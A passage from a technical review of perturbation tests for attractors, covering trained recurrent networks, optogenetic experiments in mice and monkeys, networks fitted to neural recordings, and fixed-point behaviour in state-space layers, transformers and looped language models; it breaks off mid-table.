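*Inducing fast-slow separation enables robust learning of complex dynamics* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the largest stretch factor instead. The researchers trained 20 networks to generate the chaotic motion of the Lorenz system, whose attractor has two wings. They applied ten random noise matrices at each of ten strengths, from 0.0001 to 0.001, to every network, for a total of 2,000 perturbed runs. Each network also had an unperturbed control. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and the researchers checked whether, after the first 2,000, the state stayed on the attractor and still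 visited both wings. Comparing exact trajectories would have been useless because even a harmless change soon leads to a different trajectory in a chaotic system.

### Silencing and amplifying units

Another design changes the activity of chosen units. As with the lesions of motifs in multi-task networks, the manipulation should disrupt one behaviour and leave others intact. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) applies this design to networks trained to imitate systems that switch at random between hidden states. In these networks, noise builds up in some groups of units and drives a small set of "kick neurons", which move the state from one cluster to another.

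To test this, the researchers started perturbed and unperturbed runs from the same states and followed them for 60 steps. Both runs received identical noise, because otherwise a missing switch might have been due to chance. Suppressing the kick neurons, or the noise that reached them, prevented the switches. Amplifying them sent the state past the opposite cluster. Manipulating units outside the noise-integrating groups left the switching intact, which makes it unlikely that just any manipulation of similar size would have stopped it.

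Silencing a unit can affect the output through the unit's connections to the output layer and through its connections to other recurrent units. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) separates these effects in a network that decides where to stop along a track. The researchers set one unit's recurrent output to zero but kept its connection to the output layer, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They also calculated the inputs in advance for a constant speed. Otherwise, silencing a unit could have changed the network's behaviour and therefore its later inputs, obscuring the unit's direct effect.

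### The shortest push that changes a decision

To change a network's decision, a push has to carry the state across a separatrix. It is tempting to push directly towards the attractor for the other decision, but the nearest part of the separatrix usually lies in a different direction. A two-variable flow illustrates this:

$$\dot x = u - u^3 + 2y, \qquad \dot y = -y, \qquad \text{where } u = x + 2y .$$

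Combining the two equations gives $\dot u = u - u^3$, so the attractors are at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the separatrix is the line $x + 2y = 0$. The table shows what happens to a state at the left attractor.

| Direction of the push | Distance to the separatrix | Result of a push of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the other attractor, $(1,0)$ | 1 | Returns to the left attractor |
| Perpendicular to the separatrix, $(1,2)$ | 0.45 | Moves to the right attractor |

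The shortest push points 63° away from the other attractor. It works because the displacement in $y$, as it decays, moves $x$ to the right. The same non-normal effect can make a push grow, so directions with strong transient growth are good ones to search for a nearby boundary.

*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) defines the *excitability threshold* as the shortest distance from one attractor to the basin of another. It also considers which states the network can reach in one step with inputs from a given range. This matters because even a short push is of little practical use if no input can produce it.

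Dabholkar and Barak search for the shortest push using the function $\psi$ from their Koopman method, which is zero on the separatrix. From a starting state $x_0$, they look for a state $x$ that minimizes

$$|\psi(x)| + \gamma\,\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2 .$$

The first term draws $x$ towards the separatrix, and the second keeps it close to the starting state. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

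One study compared two pushes of the same size from the same state in a 3-unit network that stores two bits. The push chosen using the separatrix moved the network to a different attractor, while the push aimed directly at that attractor failed. In a 64-unit network that stores one bit, the study compared the length of its push with the distance to the separatrix along the straight line to the other attractor and along random curves between the two attractors. The push was shorter than all of these distances. The straight line is the more meaningful comparison, because random curves need not cross the separatrix near the starting state.

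These examples show that aiming at the other attractor can make a push longer than necessary, but they do not prove that no shorter push exists. The optimization can stop at a point on the separatrix that is only locally closest. Repeating it from several starting guesses makes this less likely. The experimenter can also test the predicted push by running the network after slightly shorter and slightly longer ones, since only the longer push should change the decision.

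### A plan that came back

A sustained push requires an extra check after it ends. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) used one in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* to compare a handcrafted planning network with trained ones. The task was to move around a four-by-four grid where the reward at each location changed with every move. In the handcrafted network, separate groups of neurons represent where the agent will be after one move, two moves and so on. Neurons excite each other if they represent neighbouring locations at successive moves, so the network's fixed points represent whole paths through the grid.

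Jensen and colleagues trained 800-unit networks to choose the best next move and found that the networks also represented future locations. To test whether these representations behaved like attractors, they set up a grid with two good paths, worth 7 and 6.1 points. Once a network had settled on the better path, they applied a constant extra input in the direction that represented one location on the other path, two moves ahead. They held the input for ten time steps (100 network updates), then removed it and ran the network for another ten time steps.

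A weak push (strength 0.3) left the plan unchanged, while a strong one (strength 10) switched the trained network to the whole alternative path, including locations the push had not targeted. As a control, Jensen and colleagues applied pushes of equal size in random directions, which should have less effect than a push towards another plausible plan.

After the strong push ended, the handcrafted network kept the alternative plan, so it had two stable states in this situation. The trained network returned to the original plan and appeared to have only one. While the push was held, it changed the trained network's frozen input and created a new stable state, which disappeared when the push ended.

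The one-unit network shows the same difference. With $w = 0.9$, a constant input of 0.1 holds the activity near 0.50, but the activity decays to zero when the input ends. With $w = 1.1$, the same input can move the activity from the lower attractor to the upper one, where it remains. While the input is on, both networks can look as if they have switched to a new memory.

The recovery period lasted 20 times the time constant of the trained network's units, long enough for an ordinary fast transient to fade. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the unperturbed trained network has a single stable fixed point. The experiment is strong evidence that the alternative path was not a second stable fixed point, but pushing the network towards one alternative can't rule out attractors elsewhere.

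### Noise in a place-cell network

Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, pushed a network in random directions while it performed its task. It had 500 recurrent units and 100 output units, and its task was to track position in six simulated rooms from velocity and a signal identifying the room. After training, many output units resembled *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

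Pettersen and colleagues ran the network on 1,000 trajectories of 800 steps in a square room. At step 400 they added random noise to every recurrent unit, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and set any negative activities to zero. Because the network's position in the room kept changing, it had no single resting state to return to. They therefore combined the trajectories to map, for each time step, where in the room each unit was active, and compared the maps from before and after the noise.

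The noise temporarily disrupted the maps, and more noise led to a longer recovery. Long after the noise, the maps closely resembled the earlier ones, although the network had not been trained with noise. This is good evidence that the network's usual activity patterns attract nearby states, at least for random perturbations of this size.

Another possible explanation was that the network used later encounters with walls to correct its estimate of its position, since the simulated paths turned away from walls. Pettersen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without velocity input from the moment the noise was added, which removed that source of correction.

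The network's recovery also shows why perturbing it can be more informative than examining its weights. Several eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix had magnitudes above 1, which would make a linear network unstable. But this network's units cannot have negative activity, and silent units do not contribute to the Jacobian. The eigenvalues of the full weight matrix therefore need not describe the dynamics near any state the network visits.

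### Common errors and how to avoid them

A perturbation can move a network into a state it never otherwise reaches. The result may then be accurate but irrelevant to the task, such as an attractor that no normal trial would reach. Gradually strengthening a familiar input makes this less likely. Experimenters who change the state directly can check whether the perturbed state is unusual by comparing its distance from the nearest recorded state with the usual distance between recorded states. Some states are impossible, such as those with negative activity in a ReLU network, so Pettersen and colleagues set negative values to zero after adding noise.

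A large effect from a push in a chosen direction means little unless equally large pushes in random directions have less effect. Even this control can be too easy to pass, because in a network of $N$ units a random push of length $L$ typically has a component of only about $L/\sqrt N$ along any particular direction. If the nearest part of the separatrix is flat and lies at distance $d$, a random push typically has to be about $8d$ long to cross it in a 64-unit network, and about $32d$ in a 1,000-unit network. Recovery from random noise therefore does not show that an attractor is far from its boundary in every direction. A chosen direction can also have a larger effect than random ones simply because the network's activity varies along it. Drawing the random directions from the space that the activity normally occupies is a fairer comparison.

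Changing the frozen input during the test can also change the result. In the earlier one-unit example, a constant bias of only 0.01 moved the unstable point far enough that the same push led to a different attractor. When the input keeps changing, the basin boundary moves too. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives an example in which the input switches the network between two maps, each with its own saddle. At any moment, the boundary lies between those of the two maps, so the same push can cross it at one step but not at another. The perturbed run and its baseline therefore need the same inputs at the same times.

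If the experimenter reads the result too early, transient growth can make a stable network look unstable, and an undecided state near a saddle can look stable. *Escape from an attractor generated by recurrent exit* (2020) analyzes a model of bursts of activity in networks of neurons, in which noise repeatedly carries the state across the separatrix and back before it escapes. Crossing the separatrix is therefore not enough to count as a change of decision in a noisy network. The experimenter has to continue the run until the state has settled near an attractor, and repeat it with different noise to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

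## 2019–2026: testing for attractors in brains and in networks fitted to recordings

In an artificial network, an experimenter can push the state in any direction and compare the outcome with an identical run that had no push. Experimenters can do neither in a brain. They don't know its equations, their recordings usually capture only a small fraction of its neurons, and they can't freeze the inputs from other areas. No trial repeats exactly, so they have to use an average over many trials as the baseline.

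Researchers usually push a brain's state with *optogenetics*, in which they make certain neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and then excite or silence those neurons with light. They can't fully choose the direction of the push, because it depends on which neurons respond to the light and which others those neurons influence. Researchers can use these experiments to distinguish between explanations that predict different recoveries from the push, but they seldom map a basin or measure an eigenvalue this way.

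### Two attractors for a planned lick

In a common task for mice, a cue tells the animal to lick left or right, but it must wait before licking. During the wait, activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), part of the frontal cortex, ramps towards a level that depends on the planned direction. This activity could be moving along a line attractor, approaching one of two separate attractors, or following an input from another area. In 2019 Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues briefly shifted ALM activity with light during the wait.

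One-variable models illustrate what each account predicts. The state is 1 when the mouse plans to lick right and $-1$ when it plans to lick left. In the table, the state starts at 1.

| Account | Rule | After a push to 0.2 | After a push to −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | $\dot x = 0$ | Stays at 0.2 | Stays at −0.4 |
| Two attractors | $\dot x = x - x^3$ | Returns to 1 | Moves to −1 |
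| Constant outside input | $\dot x = 1 - x$ | Returns to 1 | Returns to 1 |

In the mice, activity usually recovered to the level for the planned lick. Occasionally it moved to the level for the other side, and the mouse licked in the wrong direction. The recoveries are evidence against a line attractor, on which the shift should have lasted, and the switches against a passive circuit that follows a fixed input. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* concludes that the ramp reflects discrete attractors driven by an external input.

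The experiment did not show that the attractors belong to ALM alone. According to *Light Up the Brain*, silencing the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, almost abolished ALM activity during the wait, and silencing ALM strongly reduced activity in the thalamus. The two areas seem to sustain each other's activity. Earlier experiments showed that the other hemisphere also matters, because the plan recovered after researchers silenced the premotor cortex on one side but not after they silenced both sides.

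*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* offers another explanation for the recovery. Its model predicts a similar selective recovery because a feedback loop through the thalamus corrects errors in cortical activity that would affect the coming movement. The full loop still has an attractor, though the cortex may not have one on its own. The switches are harder to explain with this model, since a controller with a fixed target should always return activity to that target.

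### Pushing the motor cortex during a reach

During an arm movement the state never rests, so the question is which pushes affect its later course. O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2025), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, a preprint first posted in 2022, compared three accounts of the motor cortex:

- It is a *reservoir*, with rich dynamics in many directions, of which any one task uses only a few. Almost any push should set off a long and complicated response.
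- Its slow dynamics occupy only a few directions. Pushes along those directions should last, and others should fade.
- Other areas drive it along a fixed path. Every push should fade quickly.

Researchers made excitatory neurons in the premotor and primary motor cortex of two macaques sensitive to light. On randomly chosen trials, they shone light on these neurons for 200 milliseconds, at times ranging from before the target appeared to the start of the reach. The light moved the neural state farther than the greatest distance between any two states on trials without light. Yet the displacement faded rapidly once the light went off, and the reaches themselves were unaffected. The only change in behaviour was a modest delay in starting to move when light reached the premotor cortex at the same time as the "go" signal.

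This result counts against the reservoir account, because a simulated reservoir gave long-lasting responses to random pushes, unlike the monkeys' neurons. The fast recovery fits both other accounts, so O'Shea and colleagues also stimulated the cortex with electric current. The responses to current lasted longer and were more complicated, and some reaches changed. If other areas held the circuit to a fixed path, it should not respond this way.

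The fast recovery was still puzzling because the light had displaced the state strongly within the 16 to 18 directions that contain most of the activity during reaching, where one would expect slow dynamics. A linear model fitted to ordinary trials wrongly predicted a slow recovery. When O'Shea and colleagues included the stimulated trials in the fit, the model reproduced the fast recovery with a non-normal matrix. In this model, the push from the light resembles the colour pulse in the selection-vector example, which at first moved the state along the line but lay entirely in a decaying mode. The directions in which activity varies most can therefore differ from the directions that control what happens next. The model needed the stimulated trials to reproduce the fast recovery, so it did not predict it.

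The experiment does not show how much of the dynamics arises in the motor cortex itself, because electric current also excites fibres that connect to other areas, and the lasting response may have travelled through them.

### Along and off a line in the hypothalamus

In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair, Karigo and colleagues reported that activity in a group of hypothalamic neurons in male mice moves along an approximate line attractor as aggression rises and falls. They inferred this from a model fitted to recordings, so the slow activity might have come from another area. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested the finding by stimulating individual neurons.

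Vinograd and colleagues needed a microscope that works only when the mouse's head is held still, and a mouse held that way can't fight. But the same line appeared when a mouse watched others fight, and about 70% of the neurons that contributed to it were the same in watching and fighting. They fitted each mouse's neural activity with a *switching linear model*, a set of linear systems that apply in different parts of state space. The model had one slow direction, along the line, and one faster direction off it. They then removed the fighting mice and used light to stimulate five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the two directions, in 2-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

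If the slow direction has a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of a pulse should remain after 20 seconds, and just after the third of three equal pulses the total should be about two and a half times the initial effect of one. With a time constant of 5 seconds, less than 2% of each pulse would remain and nothing would build up. The results matched this contrast:

- In eight mice, pulses to neurons for the slow direction added up. Activity sank slowly between pulses without returning to its starting level, and it stopped building up after the third pulse.
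- In seven mice, pulses to neurons for the faster direction moved the state off the line, and it returned to near its earlier position before the next pulse.
- After pulses along the line had moved the state, a push off the line brought it back to the new position and not to the original one.
- Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither direction did not move the state along either.

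The mice had no fight to watch during these tests, so slow sensory input can't explain the build-up. Persistence within single cells is harder to exclude. Neurons that the light had not targeted also accumulated activity, but they could have been following the five targeted neurons, whose own activity may have persisted. Across eight mice, the line's time constant was longer in those whose slow-direction neurons influenced one another more strongly ($r^2 = 0.87$), which is better evidence for a network mechanism.

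The network may also need less fine-tuning than the usual line attractor. In simulations by Vinograd and colleagues, connections acting for about 0.1 seconds could not produce the observed time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, but those acting for about 20 seconds could. The earlier single-unit model, with time constant $\tau/(1-w)$, shows why slow connections help. To reach 100 seconds, fast connections ($\tau = 0.1$) need $w = 0.999$, and weakening them by 1% cuts the time constant to 9 seconds. Slow connections ($\tau = 20$) need only $w = 0.8$, and the same weakening cuts the time constant only to 96 seconds.

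The test can't distinguish a row of nearly stable states from a single resting state with one very slow mode, because both predict the same results over a minute or two. Vinograd and colleagues themselves suggest that the circuit may be a leaky integrator.

In a companion study of female mice, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, researchers briefly silenced hypothalamic neurons and fitted a model without data from the silencing or the 20 seconds after it. The model predicted how the neural state would return to the line attractor.

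### Fitting a network to recorded neurons

The fitted model can also be a recurrent network. Its units stand for the recorded neurons, and training adjusts its weights to reproduce their activity rather than to perform a task. Researchers can then search the fitted network for fixed points, which they can't do in the brain.

The direct method runs the network through a whole trial and reduces the squared difference between its activity and the recording. Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023), in *CORNN*, use a faster one that predicts a single step at a time. Their units follow

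$$r_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_i(t) + \alpha \tanh\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\, r_j(t) + \text{input}_i(t)\Big).$$

The recording gives $r$ at both times, so the value of the tanh term is known. The weights into each unit can then be found by a separate regression. In simulations, this was about a hundred times faster than traditional methods.

A fitted network can reproduce activity closely and still have the wrong weights. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic fitted rank-one networks to the activity of known rank-one networks trained to make decisions. The fits explained 97% of the variance in activity, but the correlation between the fitted and true weights was only 0.50. In a rank-one network with weights $m_i n_j/N$, the part of $n$ at right angles to both $m$ and the input directions has no effect on the dynamics, so the data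 can't determine it. When Valente and colleagues removed that part from both networks, the correlation rose to 0.99, but in a harder rank-two task it reached only 0.63.

Different mechanisms can also fit the same data. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a large family of line-attractor models of the circuit that holds a zebrafish's eyes still. The models differ in the strength of recurrent excitation and inhibition. Valente and colleagues found that a rank-one network captured most features of the 2013 prefrontal recordings from monkeys. But Pagan and colleagues showed that rank-one networks, when described by their firing rates, can solve that task only by input modulation, so choosing rank one determined the mechanism before the fitting began.

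### Inputs that look like recurrence

Suppose that a neuron's own activity halves at every step, and that it also receives an unrecorded input that fades slowly:

$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + 0.4 \times 0.9^{\,t}, \qquad x(0) = 1 .$$

The solution is $x(t) = 0.9^{\,t}$, the same as the activity of a neuron with an eigenvalue of 0.9 and no input. A model fitted without the input would therefore make the circuit appear to hold its activity far longer than it does.

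In a simulation in *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) drove a network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and fitted its activity with networks that had no input. The faster the sine wave, the larger the imaginary parts of the fitted eigenvalues. Jamkhandi and colleagues count this as a success because the eigenvalues captured the rhythm of the activity. But the original network's recurrent weights were the same at every frequency, so the fitted weights must have reproduced the effect of the input. The method was more convincing on a network trained on MemoryPro, a task that requires remembering a direction. There it recovered the central fixed point and the ring that Driscoll and colleagues had described.

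In 2023 Galgali, Sahani and Mante proposed separating recurrence from input by studying *residuals*, the differences between single trials and the average trial. If the input is the same on every trial, subtracting the average removes it, and the brain's own variability acts as a series of small perturbations. In the example, a trial that starts 0.1 above the average is 0.05 above it after one step and 0.025 above it after two, which gives the true eigenvalue of 0.5.

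They applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques making decisions. The residuals decayed throughout the task, so the recurrent dynamics appeared stable. During eye movements, the average activity rotated strongly through state space, but the residuals suggested that inputs from other areas drove the rotation. This evidence is useful because it doesn't require stimulation, but it depends on the unrecorded input being the same on every trial of a given type.

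### Attractors that come from missing neurons

When the unrecorded activity varies from trial to trial, residuals can mislead as well. Consider two neurons in a chain. The first, $h$, receives random input and excites the second, $y$, which sends nothing back:

$$h(t+1) = 0.8\,h(t) + \text{noise}, \qquad y(t+1) = 0.8\,y(t) + h(t) .$$

An experimenter who records only $y$ might fit the model $y(t+1) = c\,y(t)$. With unlimited data, the best value is $c = 2(0.8)/(1 + 0.8^2)$, or about 0.976, and the model explains 95% of the variance in the next value of $y$.

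| | Real circuit | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest eigenvalue | 0.8 | 0.976 |
| Time constant | 4.5 steps | 40 steps |
| Part of a push to $y$ that remains after 10 steps | 11% | 78% |

The error arises because the hidden neuron's activity, $h$, is usually high when $y$ is high. Input from the hidden neuron slows the decay of $y$, but the model represents this effect as $y$ sustaining itself. A purely feedforward chain therefore looks almost like a line attractor. Neither more trials nor an analysis of the residuals would reveal the error, but perturbing $y$ directly would reveal it within a few steps.

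William Qian and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024 with larger simulated networks. They fitted models to a subset of the units in networks with feedforward or low-rank connections, and some of the fitted models had attractor structure that the original networks lacked, even when the models' units followed the same equations as the original ones. This is a serious concern for fixed-point analysis of fitted networks, because recordings nearly always miss most of a circuit.

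Das and Fiete showed in 2020 that, even with unlimited data from every neuron in a circuit, standard methods for inferring connections from recordings tend to find false ones between neurons that are strongly correlated but not connected. If the model's equations differ at all from the circuit's, the true connections can't fully account for the correlations in the model, so the fit adds false ones. The problem is worst in strongly recurrent networks, which have high correlations and are the most likely to have attractors. Das and Fiete suggested recording while suppressing the circuit's activity, which pushes the circuit far from its usual states and may reduce the bias.

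### Testing a fitted network on new perturbations

Recording only some of the neurons doesn't always ruin a fit. Dinc and colleagues tested CORNN on a simulated network of 5,000 units that produced a timed response. They recorded 500 of the units and fitted a network with slightly wrong time constants to that activity. They then gave both networks a small distracting input that had not occurred in the data. The fitted network responded as the original did and returned to the same trajectory, although its weights were largely wrong.

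This is evidence that a model fitted to a tenth of a network's units can capture an attractor, at least when the disturbances are small and the network's activity is fairly simple. Dinc and colleagues still caution that any claim about attractors in a real circuit needs a perturbation experiment.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, used such predictions as their main test. They first simulated two circuits, each with two areas, A and B. In one circuit, A excites B but receives no input from B, while in the other the connections run both ways. Activity on ordinary trials is almost identical in the two circuits, so only a perturbation can distinguish them clearly.

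Sourmpis and colleagues fitted two kinds of network to these circuits. One was a standard network in which any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The other had biological constraints: its units produced spikes, each unit could only excite or only inhibit (*Dale's law*), inhibitory units had no connections to other areas, and connections between areas were sparse. They then excited or silenced area B and measured how often area A responded.

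They repeated the comparison with recordings from mice that licked a spout after feeling a whisker move, fitting 1,500 neurons from six areas of the cortex. Here the networks had to predict the change in how often the mice licked when one area at a time was silenced. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| | Standard network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch on ordinary trials, simulated circuits | 0.16–0.17 | 0.18–0.19 |
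| Error in the effect of perturbations, simulated circuits | 48.5 points | 7 points |
| Mismatch on ordinary trials, mice | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Error in the effect of perturbations, mice | 21 points | 16 points |

(Points are percentage points of the probability that the area responds or the mouse licks.) In both cases, the network that fitted ordinary trials better was worse at predicting perturbations, so relying on the fit to ordinary activity would have meant choosing the wrong model.

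The improvement in mice was statistically significant but modest, and the constrained network underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas. Most of the benefit came from Dale's law and local inhibition, while adding spikes made no significant difference in the simulated circuits. Sourmpis and colleagues point out that the light acts on particular cell types. A network without these two rules can get even the immediate effect of the light wrong, for instance if its inhibitory units in B suppress A directly. The results are therefore good evidence for constraints that match the perturbation, but weaker evidence that biological detail helps in general.

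### The right states with the wrong dynamics

Recovering a circuit's unobserved variables would seem to show that a model has found the mechanism. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, a preprint from September, tested this on a simulated neuron whose equations are known. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the voltage of a neuron depends on three hidden variables, $n$, $m$ and $h$, which describe its ion channels. Each relaxes towards a level set by the voltage $V$. For $m$, the equation is

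$$\dot m = \frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau_m(V)} .$$

Zang and colleagues trained models on current and voltage alone. They then fitted a decoder to estimate the hidden variables from a model's internal state and the voltage, and tested whether the estimates also changed at the right speed. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the decoded values of the hidden variable $m$ had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The velocities the models implied for $m$ had an average $R^2$ of only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the number of internal variables.

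One reason for the gap is that the first test was easy. The voltage alone predicted $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.976, which left little for the models to add. Another is that $m$ changes fast. An error $e$ in the value of $m$ contributes an error of $-e/\tau_m$ to its velocity. With a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the value causes an error of 0.1 per millisecond in the velocity, fifty times as much as with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A second error, in the learned dynamics, can add to this one or cancel it, so models that decode $m$ equally well can have very different dynamics.

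Known, correct dynamics expressed in different coordinates scored 0.970 or higher on the velocity test, so a high score was possible. But the study used one simulated neuron and particular models and decoders, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a network fitted to brain recordings.

Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of an equation-learning method, one with the experimenter's command as an input and one without. Both recovered the hidden variables about equally well under unfamiliar conditions, with an $R^2$ of about 0.74. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the version with the input predicted velocities with an $R^2$ of 0.63, while the version without it had an $R^2$ of $-0.12$, worse than always predicting the average.

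## 2019–2026: state-space models, looped transformers and other large models

Most of the networks analyzed so far had fewer than a thousand units. Large language models have billions of weights, and most of these models are not recurrent. Whether fixed-point analysis applies to such a model depends on which computation the model repeats, whether it uses the same map each time, and whether its state can return to an earlier value.

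| Model | What repeats | Same map each time? | Can the state return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space layer | An update for every token | Yes, if the input is frozen | Yes, it settles at a single point |
| Transformer, from layer to layer | A layer | No, each layer has its own weights | The layers run out first |
| Transformer, generating text | The whole model | Yes | No, the text keeps growing |
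| Looped model | A block of layers | Yes, for a given prompt | Yes |

(A *token* is a word or part of a word.)

### State-space layers

A *state-space layer* updates its state linearly. In the simplest case, one component of the state follows

$$h(t+1) = a\,h(t) + b\,x(t), \qquad |a| < 1 .$$

Albert Gu and colleagues made such layers practical for long sequences in 2021 with a model called S4. If the input is frozen at $x$, setting $h(t+1)$ equal to $h(t)$ gives a single fixed point,

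$$h^* = \frac{b\,x}{1-a} .$$

Each step multiplies the distance to this point by $a$, so every starting state converges to it. The layer therefore can't store a bit by settling in one of two attractors, as the one-unit tanh network with $w = 1.1$ does. Instead, it holds information in slowly decaying modes, with a time constant of about 1,000 steps when $a = 0.999$.

In Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, the coefficients depend on the input. Freezing the input also freezes $a$, so there is still only one fixed point. But the layer's rate of forgetting can now change from one token to the next. Suppose $a$ is 0 when a pulse arrives and 0.999 when the input is blank. Each pulse then replaces the old value, and the layer holds the new one for hundreds of steps. As in Sussillo and Barak's averaging network, a search for exact fixed points would miss this memory.

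The effect of perturbing such a layer is easy to predict. If two copies start in different states and receive the same inputs, each step multiplies the difference between their states by $a$, however large the difference is. The layer has only one basin of attraction, so a perturbation cannot move the state into another.

The same reasoning extends to a stack of these layers, provided that every coefficient $a$ stays clearly below 1 in magnitude. Under a frozen input the first layer settles, so the second layer's input becomes constant and it settles too, and so on up the stack. A stack that settles can't keep alternating throughout a run of the letter a, as the earlier even-or-odd task requires, so on a long enough run even slight noise will hide the answer. A coefficient of exactly $-1$ for each letter a and $1$ for each letter b would solve the problem, but then the state would no longer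 settle.

### Transformers from layer to layer

An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a vector for every token in its context. Each layer adds an update to all of them:

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad \ell = 0, \dots, L-1 .$$

Here $x^\ell$ holds all the vectors after $\ell$ layers. The function $f^\ell$ has different weights in each layer, so there is no single map to repeat. The process also stops after 6 to about 100 layers, whereas an attractor is defined by what happens over unlimited time.

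In the single-author preprint *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) recommends finite measures for transformers, such as the greatest factor by which the layers can stretch a small perturbation. Farid measured this factor in training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. In the six-layer Pythia-70M, training raised the typical factor for a single layer from about 2 to about 10, after adjusting for the general growth of the vectors.

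Together, the layers stretched perturbations much less than they would have if their stretching directions had matched. If two layers each double a perturbation in one direction and halve it in another, the perturbation can grow fourfold when their directions match, but it returns to its original size when the second layer halves what the first doubled. In Pythia-70M, the stretching of the whole stack fell from 67% to 36% of what perfect alignment would have produced, on a logarithmic scale. The measurements covered only two small models and eight prompts of 16 tokens, so the results may not hold for larger models.

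### Repetition loops

Text generation applies the same map repeatedly, because the same weights produce every token. But each new token lengthens the context, so the model's full state never returns to an earlier value. A model that keeps writing the same sentence is in a loop only if one considers just the recent tokens. Farid therefore treats repetition loops as attractors of a *projection*, a reduced view of the state.

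Repeated paraphrasing comes closer to a true cycle, because each new version replaces the last instead of adding to it. Farid cites a 2025 study in which texts paraphrased this way ended up alternating between two versions, even with random sampling.

To measure ordinary loops, Farid gave 40 prompts each to GPT-2 and Pythia-160M and always chose the most likely next token. Within 320 tokens, each model entered a loop on 37 of the prompts, and a typical loop was about 22 tokens long.

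Random sampling gives the text a chance to leave. A model assigns each possible token a score, and at *temperature* $T$ it chooses a token with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$. If the token that continues the loop leads its closest rival by $\Delta$, and all other tokens are negligible, the probability of leaving at that step is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/T}} .$$

The table applies this formula to the smallest lead in each cycle, using Farid's median values for GPT-2.

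| Cycle of the loop | Smallest lead $\Delta$ | Chance of leaving at $T = 0.5$ | Chance of leaving at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% | 3% |

The true chance of escape per cycle is higher, because a cycle has many steps and each has several rival tokens. A loop becomes harder to leave as it continues, because the model assigns a higher probability to repeating the text. In most loops the repeated token's lead over its rivals levelled off within a few cycles, so sampling would eventually escape, though perhaps not before the text ends.

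Farid also tried to break the loops. With GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.3, raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Going back to the start of the loop and sampling again, at a temperature of 0.5, removed all exact loops but left 91% of the texts repetitive. Farid's explanation is that the loop is stored in the context, while these methods only change how the model chooses tokens.

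The exponential escape law follows almost directly from the sampling formula, so confirming it is a weak test. The growth in the lead is more informative, but the loop measurements cover only models with up to about a billion weights. Exact repetition may also be the wrong thing to look for in models trained to reason step by step. At a temperature of 0.2, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B never looped exactly, but it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words. It ran out of tokens on 13 of 18 maths problems.

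### Deep equilibrium models and looped models

Fixed-point analysis applies most directly to models that repeat one map on a state of fixed size. In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun proposed the *deep equilibrium model*, which makes the fixed point part of the architecture. Its internal state for an input $x$ is the solution of

$$z^* = F(z^*, x),$$

and a numerical solver finds it. Training requires the effect of each weight $\theta$ on the solution. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

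$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian at $z^*$. The formula involves only the final state, so the computer doesn't have to store the solver's intermediate steps. In one dimension, the inverse is $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 2 for an eigenvalue of 0.5 and 100 for 0.99. A slow mode therefore makes training sensitive as well as making the solver slow.

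A *looped model* is a transformer that applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. It may have ordinary layers before and after this block. It usually repeats the block a set number of times, whether or not its state has settled. The main attraction is that a user can use more computation on a problem without a larger model or a longer written chain of reasoning.

### Do looped models settle?

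Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether four looped language models reach a fixed point. They used 256 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. For each layer, they treated the state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point and measured its distance from the state after $r$ loops.

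| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Loops in training | Input supplied at every loop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |
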